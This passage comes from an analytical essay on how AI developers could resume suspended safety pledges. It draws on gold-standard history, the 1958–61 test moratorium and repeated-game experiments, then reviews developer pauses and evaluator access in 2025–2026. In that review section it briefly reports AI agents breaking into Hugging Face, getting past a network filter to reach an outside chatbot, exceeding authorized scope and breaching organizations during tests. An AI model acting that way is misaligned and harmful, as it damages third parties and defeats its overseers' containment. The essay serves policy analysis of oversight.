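The best evidence that investors believed the promise comes from American bonds, some of which paid in greenbacks and others in gold. Investors accepted a lower yield on the greenback bonds, which makes sense if they expected greenbacks to rise in value before the return to gold. For most half-years from 1869 to 1878, the rise that the economist Charles Calomiris inferred from bond prices was close to the actual rise. The main exceptions were early 1869, when Congress guaranteed payment of its bonds in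 gold, and early 1876, when the coming election threatened the return. These figures start four years after the war, so they do not show what people believed during it.

Italian bonds suggest that investors considered a country's conduct as well as whether it was formally on gold. They demanded over 2 percentage points a year more from Italy than from France while Italy was off gold from 1866 to 1883, and almost nothing extra while it was on gold from 1884 to 1894. Italy then left gold again but kept its budget and money supply under control, and after 1902 the premium was only about half a point. These figures are inexact because they assume that investors foresaw exchange rates perfectly. The pattern still suggests that a developer could make its return to the pledge more believable by relaxing as little as possible during a suspension.

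Bordo and Kydland also find that high inflation in one year did not predict high inflation in the next, even in most periods when countries were off gold. This is consistent with the public expecting governments to stop printing money, but they call the evidence only suggestive because their statistical tests could easily miss a real pattern. In an earlier version of the paper, *The gold standard as a rule* (1990), they concede that outside the leading countries the rule was often more of a desirable goal than an actual rule.

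Bordo and Kydland treat the return to gold as part of the rule, but Newby (2009), in *The Suspension of the Gold Standard as Sustainable Monetary Policy*, treats it as a decision that a government could refuse to make. Her reasons are that the return date was often unknown or changed, and that returning met strong political opposition.

In her model, a central bank has to withdraw paper money to return to gold after a war, which reduces output because wages do not adjust at once. It could instead surprise everyone by printing more money, which raises output for one period. People would then stop using paper money for good and pay only in gold coins, which is less efficient. The bank returns to gold if going through the adjustment and then staying on gold is worth at least as much as the one-period gain followed by permanent use of coins. This condition has the same form as the requirement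 that K be less than 1.97, and it also relies on a trigger strategy. But here the public carries out the punishment, simply by refusing the bank's notes. Customers could punish an AI developer in a similar way only if they cared about its safeguards and had a better alternative.

Newby's account seems closer to events, because the American return passed so narrowly. She reports that surveys by Bordo and colleagues found 38 suspensions in 21 countries before the Second World War, of which 24 (63%) ended without devaluation. If developer A thought B had the same chance of returning, A would return only if restoring its own safeguards cost less than about 0.88. Governments and AI companies are very different, but the record does not support assuming that a promised return will happen.

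### Restraint that came back only by treaty

The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961 shows what can happen when parties have not agreed how to return to a pledge after suspending it. The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain stopped testing in November 1958 while they negotiated a permanent ban in Geneva. Each could detect at least some of the others' tests, and there was no higher authority over them.

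The talks stalled over inspections. The United States suggested 20 a year on Soviet territory, and in August 1960 the Soviet Union offered three, according to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*. Soviet leaders said that more would amount to spying. By June 1961 American officials worried that the Soviet Union was already testing in secret, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, a State Department account of the negotiations.

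On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear tests. A few days later President John F. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed a ban on tests in the atmosphere. The Arms Control Association notes in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* that such a ban did not require inspections. The Soviet Union, which had just restarted atmospheric tests, rejected the proposal. On 5 September, after three Soviet tests, Kennedy ordered underground tests. He approved atmospheric tests the following April, and they continued until November 1962.

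Neither side would go back to the moratorium. When the Geneva talks reopened in November 1961, Secretary of State Dean Rusk refused to promise any restraint before a treaty. He argued that the Soviet Union had broken the moratorium and that it was only fair for the American program to continue. A Soviet negotiator said his country had restarted testing because the United States was ahead. Each government therefore had a reason to keep testing even if the other stopped. Countries also keep what they learn from tests, so one that has fallen behind cannot catch up by agreeing to stop.

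The three countries returned to restraint when they signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August 1963, almost two years after the Soviet tests began. The Cuban missile crisis had made both leaders more willing to negotiate, and Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty* also credits public concern about fallout. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and underwater. It left out underground tests because the two sides never agreed on inspections. American officials began preparing larger underground tests that August.

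The Soviet Union's return to testing differed from a suspension under a safety pledge, because no clause in the moratorium allowed it. But such a clause would not have made it easier to stop again, since the parties had not said what would end a period of testing, who would stop first or how anyone would prove that it had stopped. When they did stop again, they stopped only the tests that each could detect from outside. AI developers returning from a suspension might also find it easiest to begin with the safeguards on released models, because outsiders can check those.

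### Forgiveness when accidents are possible

A developer may refuse to return because it believes its rival relaxed on purpose. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, studied how people respond when they cannot tell a deliberate defection from an accident. They had 384 people at Harvard play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which a computer sometimes reversed a player's choice. The probability of a reversal was 1/8 in most versions, 1/16 in one and zero in another. Players saw their partner's actual move but not the intended one. After each round, the game continued with probability 7/8.

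A player who cooperated lost 2 points and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8 points, depending on the version. When the partner gained 3, always defecting was the only equilibrium, and players cooperated 32% of the time. The table shows results for the other versions, based on each player's last four games.

| Benefit to partner | Chance of an error | Overall cooperation | Kept cooperating after the partner's first defection | Returned to cooperation after retaliating |
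|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/8 | 49% | 63% | 18% |
| 5 | 1/8 | 61% | 67% | 33% |
| 8 | 1/8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |
| 8 | 1/16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 8 | None | 78% | 42% | 19% |

Players were much more willing to overlook a defection, and to resume cooperating after retaliating, when the defection could have been an accident. Many wrote afterwards that they had assumed a first defection was an error. But in every version of the game, they were far more likely to overlook a first defection than to resume cooperating in any given round after they had retaliated. If developers behave similarly, avoiding an unnecessary suspension will be easier than ending one.

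The version with a benefit of 4 is closest to the two-developer example. Once 1 is subtracted from each of the developers' payoffs, the only difference is that a lone cooperator in the experiment loses 2, while a developer that keeps the pledge alone loses 1. In that version, players returned in only 18% of the rounds in which they could have. At a constant rate of 18%, returning would take between five and six rounds on average, while the developers' competition, which continues with probability 0.7, lasts about 3.3 periods on average. If two developers waited for each other to forgive, the competition could easily end before they returned to the pledge.

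Forgiveness helped when cooperation was valuable enough. Fudenberg and colleagues simulated how each strategy would do against the mix of strategies that people had used. With a benefit of 8 and an error rate of 1/8, the best strategy in use was to defect only after two defections in a row and to cooperate again as soon as the partner did. It earned 29.7 points per game, compared with 24.0 for retaliating permanently after one defection and 21.0 for always defecting. But with a benefit of 4, the best strategy in use was to wait for two bad rounds in a row and then retaliate permanently. It earned 9.0 points, and the forgiving strategy 8.7. With payoffs like the developers', then, it helped to wait before retaliating but not to resume cooperation afterwards.

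A very forgiving player can also be exploited. If everyone tolerated single defections, a player could gain by defecting every other round, so this tolerance is not an equilibrium in any version of the game. A developer known to welcome rivals back on any terms would face the same problem.

FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an atlas of repeated studies, reports that a later replication succeeded. But the players knew exactly how often accidents happened and could resume cooperating just by choosing to. Developers do not know how often their rivals slip by accident, and they have to rebuild what they suspended.

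### What a resumption term should state

A clause that permits a suspension should say what ends it. Rivals should be able to observe whether the condition has been met, and the developer that suspended its pledge should not be able to influence it easily. Britain's return to gold was delayed after 1815 partly because the Bank of England could point to unfavorable exchange rates, which its own lending had affected. A condition such as "when competitive conditions allow" would not meet these requirements. If a rival's weak safeguards caused the suspension, the pledge could resume once an outside tester finds the rival's safeguards comparable again.

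The term also needs a date when the suspension ends even if the condition has not been met. The trade rules described earlier set a limit of this kind. Without one, a rival cannot tell a long suspension from an abandoned pledge, and returning may become harder until the developer no longer wants to do it. Governments postponed dates too, so the term should treat a missed date as a deviation unless someone other than the company's executives approves an extension.

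A set order of return keeps developers from waiting for each other. In the example, the developer that returns first gives up 1, because it gets 0 instead of 1 for one period. The second, returning a period later, gives up 2, because it gets 3 instead of 5. If both would stay relaxed for good unless the first developer went first, it returns as long as its restoration cost is below 2.97. The limit for the second is still 1.97, so the developer with the higher restoration cost should go first if it trusts the other to follow. Returning in stages, as Peel's Act did by starting with gold bars, reduces what either can lose.

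Finally, the developer should say how it will prove that it has returned to the pledge. AI safeguards are harder to check than banknotes, but the developer could let the same outsiders repeat the tests they ran before the suspension and publish both sets of results. For internal safeguards, such as controls on how staff use an unreleased model, it would have to let an outsider in to inspect them.

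The table compares Peel's Act with OpenAI's and Anthropic's written terms. The Anthropic column covers the company's commitments for when it leads and for when its competitors have strong safety measures.

| | Peel's Act, 1819 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| **End condition** | None needed, because the war was over | Not stated, but the grounds lapse if the rival's safeguards become comparable | The scenario applies again, in Anthropic's judgment |
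| **Date** | Full redemption by May 1823 | None | None |
| **Order** | Gold bars first, full redemption last | None | None, but Anthropic needs evidence about rivals before it must act |
| **Proof** | Anyone can exchange notes for gold | Evidence of staying ahead of the rival, but none of returning | None specific to a return |

OpenAI's clause implies that the rival returns to its pledge first, but it sets no deadline for OpenAI to follow. If several developers adopted Anthropic's commitment on competitors with strong safety measures, each could wait for the others to return. Anthropic's regular Risk Report is the closest thing to a deadline, but a company that finds the same argument for staying suspended convincing each time never has to return.

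A workable return clause could be short. A developer that relaxed its filters on biological requests because of a rival's model could promise to restore them within 30 days of an outside tester finding the rival's filters comparable. It could also promise to restore them after six months regardless, unless its board and an independent body both approved an extension. The developer could name the tests that would show the filters had been restored, and keep employing the staff who maintain them. Keeping the staff would cost money during the suspension, but it would make the filters less expensive to restore, and rivals could take the spending as a sign that the developer intended to return to the pledge.

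## What developers did under pressure, 2025 to 2026

No developer seems to have publicly invoked a suspension clause by December 2026, so there has been no resumption to study. OpenAI's clause requires a public acknowledgment, so the lack of one is fairly good evidence that the company has not used it. The evidence is weaker for Anthropic, which could decide, without announcing it, that one of its commitments no longer applied. But developers did revise their pledges, pause training, hold back a model and promise to copy a rival's safeguard. These actions are only indirect evidence for or against the theory, but they give some idea of what developers respond to.

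### Relaxing a pledge by revising it

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied its ASL-3 protections, because tests suggested the model might help novices build biological weapons. In 2023 the company had promised to define the next level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Exclusive: Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the policy in force at the release did not publicly define ASL-4. An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to a revision of October 2024. The company later added that its policy did set capability thresholds for ASL-4, but the 2023 promise had also covered the tests that would warn when a model was nearing those thresholds.

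This change had nothing to do with rivals, and Anthropic did not have to show anything about them to make it. Critics suspected that developers wrote suspension clauses as excuses to use later, but so far developers have changed their pledges without invoking those clauses.

A competitor would also struggle to classify such a change. Anthropic revised its policy before releasing the model, so the release arguably broke no rule then in force, although it broke a promise that people had relied on. The main version history on Anthropic's website did not flag the dropped promise, according to Obsolete, but a marked-up document linked from the same page discussed it. A rival following a trigger strategy would have had to read that document and decide whether a disclosed revision counted as a deviation.

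Rivals may be unable to tell whether a developer has relaxed a safeguard or never had an adequate one. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company was monitoring its frontier reinforcement learning runs and internal deployments, but not every training run or use of a model that involved tools, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Nothing suggests that OpenAI created this gap to get ahead, but rivals saw only the break-in, which could have looked much the same if OpenAI had dropped a safeguard.

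### How companies scored on earlier commitments

In 2023 the White House obtained voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, including on outside testing and the protection of model weights. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the public disclosures of 16 companies against a rubric for the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, but the average was just over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

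At a 2024 summit in Seoul, companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 of the resulting frameworks against 65 criteria, and none earned half of the available points. The study calculated that companies could improve substantially by adopting the best practices their competitors already followed. It also found that commitments had sometimes weakened over time without clear justification, and that companies kept discretion over key decisions.

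The companies' own accounts are more favorable. Before the Paris summit of February 2025, OpenAI said in *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) that it remained committed to its promises from earlier summits, and it described its progress.

These scores only partly show how companies behave. The first study gives no credit to a company that keeps a promise without saying so, and the second could give a high score to a company that writes a good framework and ignores it. Companies also have security reasons not to describe how they protect their weights. Still, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found measures to protect model weights in 11 companies' policies, so companies seem more willing to promise this safeguard than to show what they have done about it. Retaliation would also be least effective here, because rivals can't easily see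 the safeguard either.

Neither study looked at whether companies responded to one another. But the peer ceiling hints that competition doesn't reliably lead companies to copy each other's best safeguards, as Amodei's "Race to the Top" supposes it does. If it did, they would have fewer safeguards left to adopt.

### The pauses and delays of 2026

The table lists the main occasions in 2026 when OpenAI or Anthropic paused development or adopted similar limits. The last column lists restarts.

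| Restraint | Date | Stated reason | Evidence from outside the company | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on models for deployment and held its largest planned run | Announced 18 August | Hugging Face incident; signs that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity | Outside researchers examined the incident | After two weeks; largest run on 28 August |
| OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | September | Safety and security work | Press coverage of OpenAI's own report | No date in its November posts |
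| OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra | Reported 28 September | More time to meet its safety standards | Anyone can see that the model is missing | Still held back on 18 November |
| Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations and paused riskier reinforcement learning | Summer; announced 31 August | Better alignment and security | None known | After several weeks |
| Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model | November to January; announced 30 November | Security of model weights; quality of alignment | Prospectus of 26 October | January, or later if needed |
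| Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait before using a new model in capability research | Announced 30 November | First step toward a speed limit on self-improvement | None known | Applies again to each model that advances the frontier |

OpenAI's first response to the Hugging Face incident was broader than the two-week pause. It stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet through tools, then decided case by case which workloads could safely restart. In August it wrote that a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting for stricter isolation, and that meeting the new standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". *Path to Astra* reports that OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August.

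The September pause followed another incident, on 20 September, in which an agent in a training run got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. The Wall Street Journal reported that GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. OpenAI explained in its November account of how it manages risk that it holds back models when it needs more time to meet its standards.

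Anthropic announced its summer pauses a month after disclosing that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured tests. According to Amodei, its later training delay did not follow any such incident. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic would postpone the training further if necessary.

The 14-day wait addresses recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human guidance. Its effect depends on how often new models arrive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. If a model that advances the frontier arrived every six weeks, the wait would keep the newest one out of capability research for a third of the time, but it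 would matter much less if one arrived every six months.

Neither company made any of these steps conditional on what a rival did. OpenAI did not say it would restart early if competitors kept training, and Anthropic did not offer to extend its delay if OpenAI joined it. An unconditional pause is easier to start because a developer doesn't have to wait for anyone, but it gives rivals no reason to pause too.

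### How much the six-week delay slowed Anthropic

Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial. It would use up almost half of a three-month lead over the nearest rival, and between an eighth and a quarter of the lead he thinks American companies have over Chinese ones.

The six-week delay looks smaller beside Anthropic's rate of progress. METR estimated that since October 2025 the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. Even if the company had made no progress during the six weeks, the other 46 weeks of a year at that pace would bring as much progress as about 87 weeks did before. Averaged over the year, its progress would still be about 1.7 times as fast as before. The company delayed only pretraining, and other research can continue without it.

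The delay may set Anthropic back more than this calculation suggests, because the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety and alignment, as one commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) pointed out. Another commenter asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one generation of models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. The dates are consistent with this, since the last of the three unreleased models finished training in September or October, but they don't confirm it. A third commenter replied that if the delay were fake, someone at the company would probably speak out.

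### The promises of 12 September

In his first essay on pacing the frontier, published on Saturday 12 September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators access like an employee's, whatever other companies did. The evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*.

Berkowitz (2026) reconstructed the replies in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, agreed after an hour, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, after two and a half. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the direction that evening but said the details needed work. Altman made the clearest promise of the three. He called the commitment to evaluators a great idea and wrote "we will do the same", TheWrap reported.

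This is the closest developers came to reciprocity in 2026. One company adopted a safeguard without conditions, and the same day its main rival promised to match it. Altman also said that companies should not wait for legislation or antitrust exemptions, according to Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’*. But such a promise is easy to make, and both companies still had to settle what the evaluators could see and publish. The investor and former Trump official David Sacks dared them to follow through voluntarily, writing that otherwise the episode would look like a bid for regulatory capture.

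Anthropic was the first to act on its promise. On 15 October, 33 days later, it announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic could not veto METR's findings but could require narrowly defined redactions, which METR could publicly question.

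Anthropic had not offered such terms from the start. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. Anthropic's other evaluators had less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, was in the lowest of three tiers, where evaluators do narrow investigations and need approval to publish.

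OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations on 16 November, 65 days after Altman's promise.

| Assessor | Task at OpenAI | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months; OpenAI approves which staff the team may speak with |
| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run at first; narrower than METR had proposed |
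| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six-week pilot; models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs by examining the inside of models | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish findings |

Critics argued that this was not employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Mother Jones objected in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI could set different terms for each assessor and often approve the members of the assessor's team. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI,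 but the assessors' own announcements support much of the criticism. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, for example, describes the six-week pilot as an initial exercise.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for such evaluations and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors could ask to speak with employees it had not already approved. OpenAI's terms for what Apollo may publish are similar to Anthropic's terms for METR. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information but not a finding that is merely unfavorable, and Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions. The terms differ more in what the evaluators can access. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

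Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approved of the choice of assessors but concluded that the program did not meet Altman's commitment. He noticed that OpenAI tied the program to its obligations under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement it had signed in late September, and did not mention Altman's promise. The accord requires less, so OpenAI may have been quietly replacing Altman's promise with the weaker one. It may also have been starting with a pilot that it intends to expand.

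OpenAI matched Anthropic late and only in part. Amodei's November essay still announced further steps, as he had said Anthropic would take, because his commitment was unconditional. Under a trigger strategy, Anthropic might have cut back METR's access instead. OpenAI therefore lost nothing from Anthropic by delivering less, though researchers it may want to hire criticized it.

Rivals learn less than one might hope even when a developer gives outside assessors generous access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which began before the September promises and was separate from them, was heavily redacted because Anthropic wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check but argued that publishing the causes of the speedup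 would give others a roadmap, according to ETV Bharat. That is a reasonable argument for hiding details of capabilities, but it is less persuasive for details of safeguards.

### Rivals that kept going

New models kept appearing despite the pauses. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, ten days after the incident at OpenAI, according to 9to5Google, though it restricted access at first. A PYMNTS headline, *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, contrasted OpenAI's August pause with Meta's acceleration. In July Alphabet, Google's parent company, had raised its planned capital spending for 2026 to between $195 billion and $205 billion, and Meta had raised the lower end of its range to $130 billion. These increases came before the pauses and so were not a response to them, but they show how much both companies had already staked on continuing.

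Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, but he also said that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. A developer can thus reject an industry-wide slowdown and still delay one of its own models.

The companies that paused also kept releasing models. OpenAI began to roll out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and released GPT-6 Cyber in November. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei called for a slower pace, and completed another training run in September or October. Altman said openly that pacing did not mean stopping, and that progress would remain rapid but slower than it could be. Outsiders cannot observe how fast a company could have gone, so almost any pace fits that description.

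No developer is known to have retaliated against another over safety. That could be because the threat of retaliation deterred everyone, but some changes might have called for a response under a strict trigger strategy. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 so that its strongest commitments depended on its lead or its rivals' safety. When OpenAI announced in August that it would change its framework, it cited an incident of its own and Astra's capabilities, not Anthropic's rewrite. Anthropic did not respond to OpenAI's limited evaluator program either. Developers do not seem to be watching one another's pledges for breaches to punish, or they don't consider these changes breaches.

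Developers can withdraw cooperation from a rival. In August 2025 Anthropic blocked OpenAI's access to its tools over a possible breach of its terms of use, according to Mezha's *OpenAI та Anthropic провели взаємну оцінку безпеки своїх моделей ШІ*. The dispute was commercial, but a developer could also cut off access in response to a rival relaxing its safeguards. The two companies still published safety tests of each other's models that month. Anthropic had raised concerns about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and OpenAI had found that Claude models often declined to answer when they might have been wrong. Their safety cooperation survived the commercial dispute, which is mildly encouraging because it suggests that they can keep the two separate.

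### Incidents, reciprocity and positioning

OpenAI's own incidents best explain its pauses. It acted immediately after the Hugging Face attack and cited the attack as a reason in August, and its second pause followed another containment failure. Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI needs to hit pause*, also linked the August slowdown to OpenAI's failure to stop its models from conspiring and hacking real targets.

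Restraint of this kind does not need a trigger strategy. If an incident convinces a developer in the two-developer example that by relaxing it would lose more than 2 per period through accidents, lawsuits and lost customers, it will keep its safeguards whatever its rival does. But that belief may fade with time or as engineers fix the fault. This restraint also does not hold back a rival that has had no such incident or considers its own systems safer.

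Reciprocity does not explain the pauses well. OpenAI paused in September without knowing its rivals' standards, and Anthropic was completing training runs during the months when OpenAI paused. The two companies' summer pauses did overlap, but both had recently discovered that their models had attacked real organizations, so a common cause is more likely than imitation.

The evidence for reciprocity is somewhat stronger in Anthropic's later delay. The commenter who mentioned the reassigned researchers also suggested that Anthropic could slow down because OpenAI had lost a similar amount of time that autumn and Chinese developers were falling behind. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, OpenAI's trouble should instead have tempted Anthropic to speed up, because the gain from relaxing is larger when the rival holds back (5 against 3) than when it does not (1 against 0). A rival's pause is a reason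 to pause only if the developer expects its choice to affect later rounds, or if the real problem is a lack of trust, as in the version of the game where relaxing alone yields 2. If the commenter is right, that would be some evidence that the companies are in a less hostile game than the standard example describes. But this is one reader's guess about motives, and Amodei gave a different reason.

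OpenAI has since made a disclosure that rivals could reciprocate. In November it published how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, had changed over time. It described this as a step toward a shared measure of progress, despite the data's competitive sensitivity. But perplexity reveals a model's capability and not its safeguards, so publishing it could make a close and hostile race more dangerous. OpenAI had also committed in September to building voluntary standards with other developers "with or without government support".

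Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, which could also explain Amodei's September essay without any appeal to values or rivals. The analyst Carolina Milanesi told TheWrap that public investors were being asked to pay for the company's credibility on safety, which such an essay reinforced. The outlet added that a call for a slower pace could lower Wall Street's expectations of how fast Anthropic should move.

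The share listing explains the delay less well. Anthropic disclosed the delay in its prospectus, where it had legal reasons to do so, and Amodei publicized it only on 30 November, less than two weeks after the shares began trading. A company that wanted to use the delay to sell shares would presumably have announced it more prominently beforehand. The simple version of the argument fails for OpenAI, because Altman said on the weekend of the September promises that the company had too much safety work to do to list its shares in 2026.

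Both companies may have been more concerned with legislators than with investors. Midterm elections were 51 days away, and Berkowitz suggested that putting safety first in public might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms it had not chosen. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* also attributed the November assessments to political pressure. They came the same week that California sued OpenAI over loss of control of its models. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected that the leaders would gain a further advantage, since a few powerful companies in one country would end up writing the standards for everyone else.

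These explanations are compatible, because a company can hold back out of fear after an incident and still choose the most flattering moment to say so. But they predict different behavior once the pressure eases. A company that mainly wanted to impress investors or legislators would probably restart quietly, while one that had raised its standards would be willing to miss its planned date if it had not met them. The next chance to see which explanation fits is in January, when Anthropic plans to start training. METR's six staff inside the company may be able to learn whether training begins then and whether the security work that justified the delay is finished.

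## What auditors, statutes and antitrust law change

Retaliation by rivals may already provide most of the deterrent against relaxing safeguards, leaving outside enforcement to provide only the rest. In the two-developer example, a developer under high pressure gains 6 by relaxing alone, then loses 3.97 through permanent retaliation. An expected penalty of about 2.03 would offset the remaining gain. A regulator could achieve this with a fine of 2.03 imposed every time, or one of 4.06 imposed half the time. Without retaliation, the expected penalty would have to be 6, about three times as much.

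A pledge with this backing needs no exception for high-pressure periods. It is worth about 9.0 to each developer at the start, compared with 7.8 for the pledge that allows suspensions, if one period in five is high-pressure.

### Detection and fines

The calculation assumes that every breach comes to light. Suppose instead that a breach comes to light only with probability h, and that the same evidence leads the rival to retaliate and the regulator to impose a fine F. A developer under high pressure then keeps its pledge if

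h × (3.97 + F) ≥ 6.

In an ordinary period, the right-hand side is 2.

| Chance that a breach comes to light | Fine needed in an ordinary period | Fine needed under high pressure |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 2.03 |
| 75% | None | 4.03 |
| 50% | 0.03 | 8.03 |
| 25% | 4.03 | 20.03 |

Better detection and larger fines can therefore substitute for each other. Raising the chance of detection from 50% to 75% halves the fine needed under high pressure. At 25%, the fine would have to be nearly seven times what a developer earns in a normal period, and a court might refuse to impose it. Unlike a larger fine, better detection also makes retaliation more likely. These figures leave out false alarms, which would expose innocent developers to both fines and retaliation.

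A regulator that wants its fines to add to the threat of retaliation has to spare developers that relax in response to a breach. A developer whose rival has relaxed gets 1 by relaxing too and 0 by keeping its pledge, so an expected fine of more than 1 for anyone who relaxes would stop it from retaliating. A rival under high pressure could then relax, pay an expected 2.03 and keep 6.97, more than the 3 it gets by keeping its pledge. If the regulator also fines developers that retaliate, its fines have to be large enough to deter breaches without retaliation.

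### What evaluators inside a company could certify

Evaluators embedded in a company could help detect the breaches that rivals are least able to see. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026) quotes a rule that Amodei wants Congress to adopt, which would require every frontier company to admit evaluators who can judge whether its safety practices are adequate and "verify that they operate as described".

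Rivals can probably rely more on an evaluator's finding that a safeguard operates as described than on a finding that it is adequate. Competent evaluators may disagree about adequacy, which is a matter of judgment, but whether a safeguard operates as described is mostly a matter of fact. An evaluator could look up when a company had planned to start training a model and confirm that the company had moved the date. The evaluator could also check that the controls on an unreleased model were switched on and count the exceptions that managers had granted. After a suspension, the evaluator could confirm that the company had restored its safeguards.

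The evaluator could report to the company's board, a regulator, rivals or the public. A board can order a correction, but it may have approved the decision in question. A regulator that wants to impose a fine needs detailed evidence, some of it confidential. Rivals need much less detail. A dated statement of whether the company kept its pledge would be enough for a trigger strategy and would reveal little about the company's models. The evaluator would have to issue this statement on a fixed schedule, because if it reported only breaches, nobody could tell whether silence meant that the company had complied or that a finding had been withheld.

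An evaluator working inside one company can't settle whether a rival's conduct allows that company to suspend its pledge. Someone inside OpenAI can read OpenAI's evidence about a competitor's safeguards but can't inspect the safeguards themselves. METR now has staff or assessment work at both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it might be able to say whether their safeguards are comparable without revealing either company's secrets to the other. Both companies would have to let METR use what it learns in this way, and nothing they have announced suggests that they have.

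Even a well-placed evaluator would miss some things. Anthropic withholds legally privileged information from METR, and executives can discuss a decision without writing it down. No evaluator can measure how fast a company would have moved without its pledge. A developer that admits no evaluators remains as hard to observe as before.

Evaluators may also not be independent of the companies they assess. In a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), Sacks said that METR was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". Townhall's opinion column *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) adds that Anthropic chose its own evaluator. Neither piece shows that METR has softened a finding, and METR's public complaints about redactions are some evidence against the charge. But an evaluator that depends on a company for access has a reason to stay on good terms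 with it. A regulator could reduce that problem by assigning evaluators. Rivals could also ask to choose one another's evaluators, since they have the most to lose from a lenient report.

### Statutes that hold developers to their own frameworks

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Such a company must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. If the company materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The act also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about compliance, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

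The act largely lets the company decide how strong its safeguards are, so a suspension clause inside the framework probably makes it lawful to relax them, as long as the company follows the clause. Relaxing them would then break the law only when the developer lacks grounds under its clause, which is close to what the penalty calculation requires.

The conditions a company attaches to its pledge would also become legally binding. If OpenAI's clause were part of its framework under the act, the attorney general could ask how the company had "rigorously confirmed" that a rival lacked comparable safeguards, and could sue if it had not. Anthropic's commitment to delay while it leads would be harder to enforce because it lapses when the company no longer believes its lead is significant, so the attorney general would have to show what Anthropic believed.

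A developer can relax its commitments without invoking a suspension clause by rewriting its framework. SB 53 allows this, but a rival would learn of the change within about a month if the developer obeyed the disclosure rule. In the earlier calculation, the rival could deter such a change even if it took almost seven months to respond.

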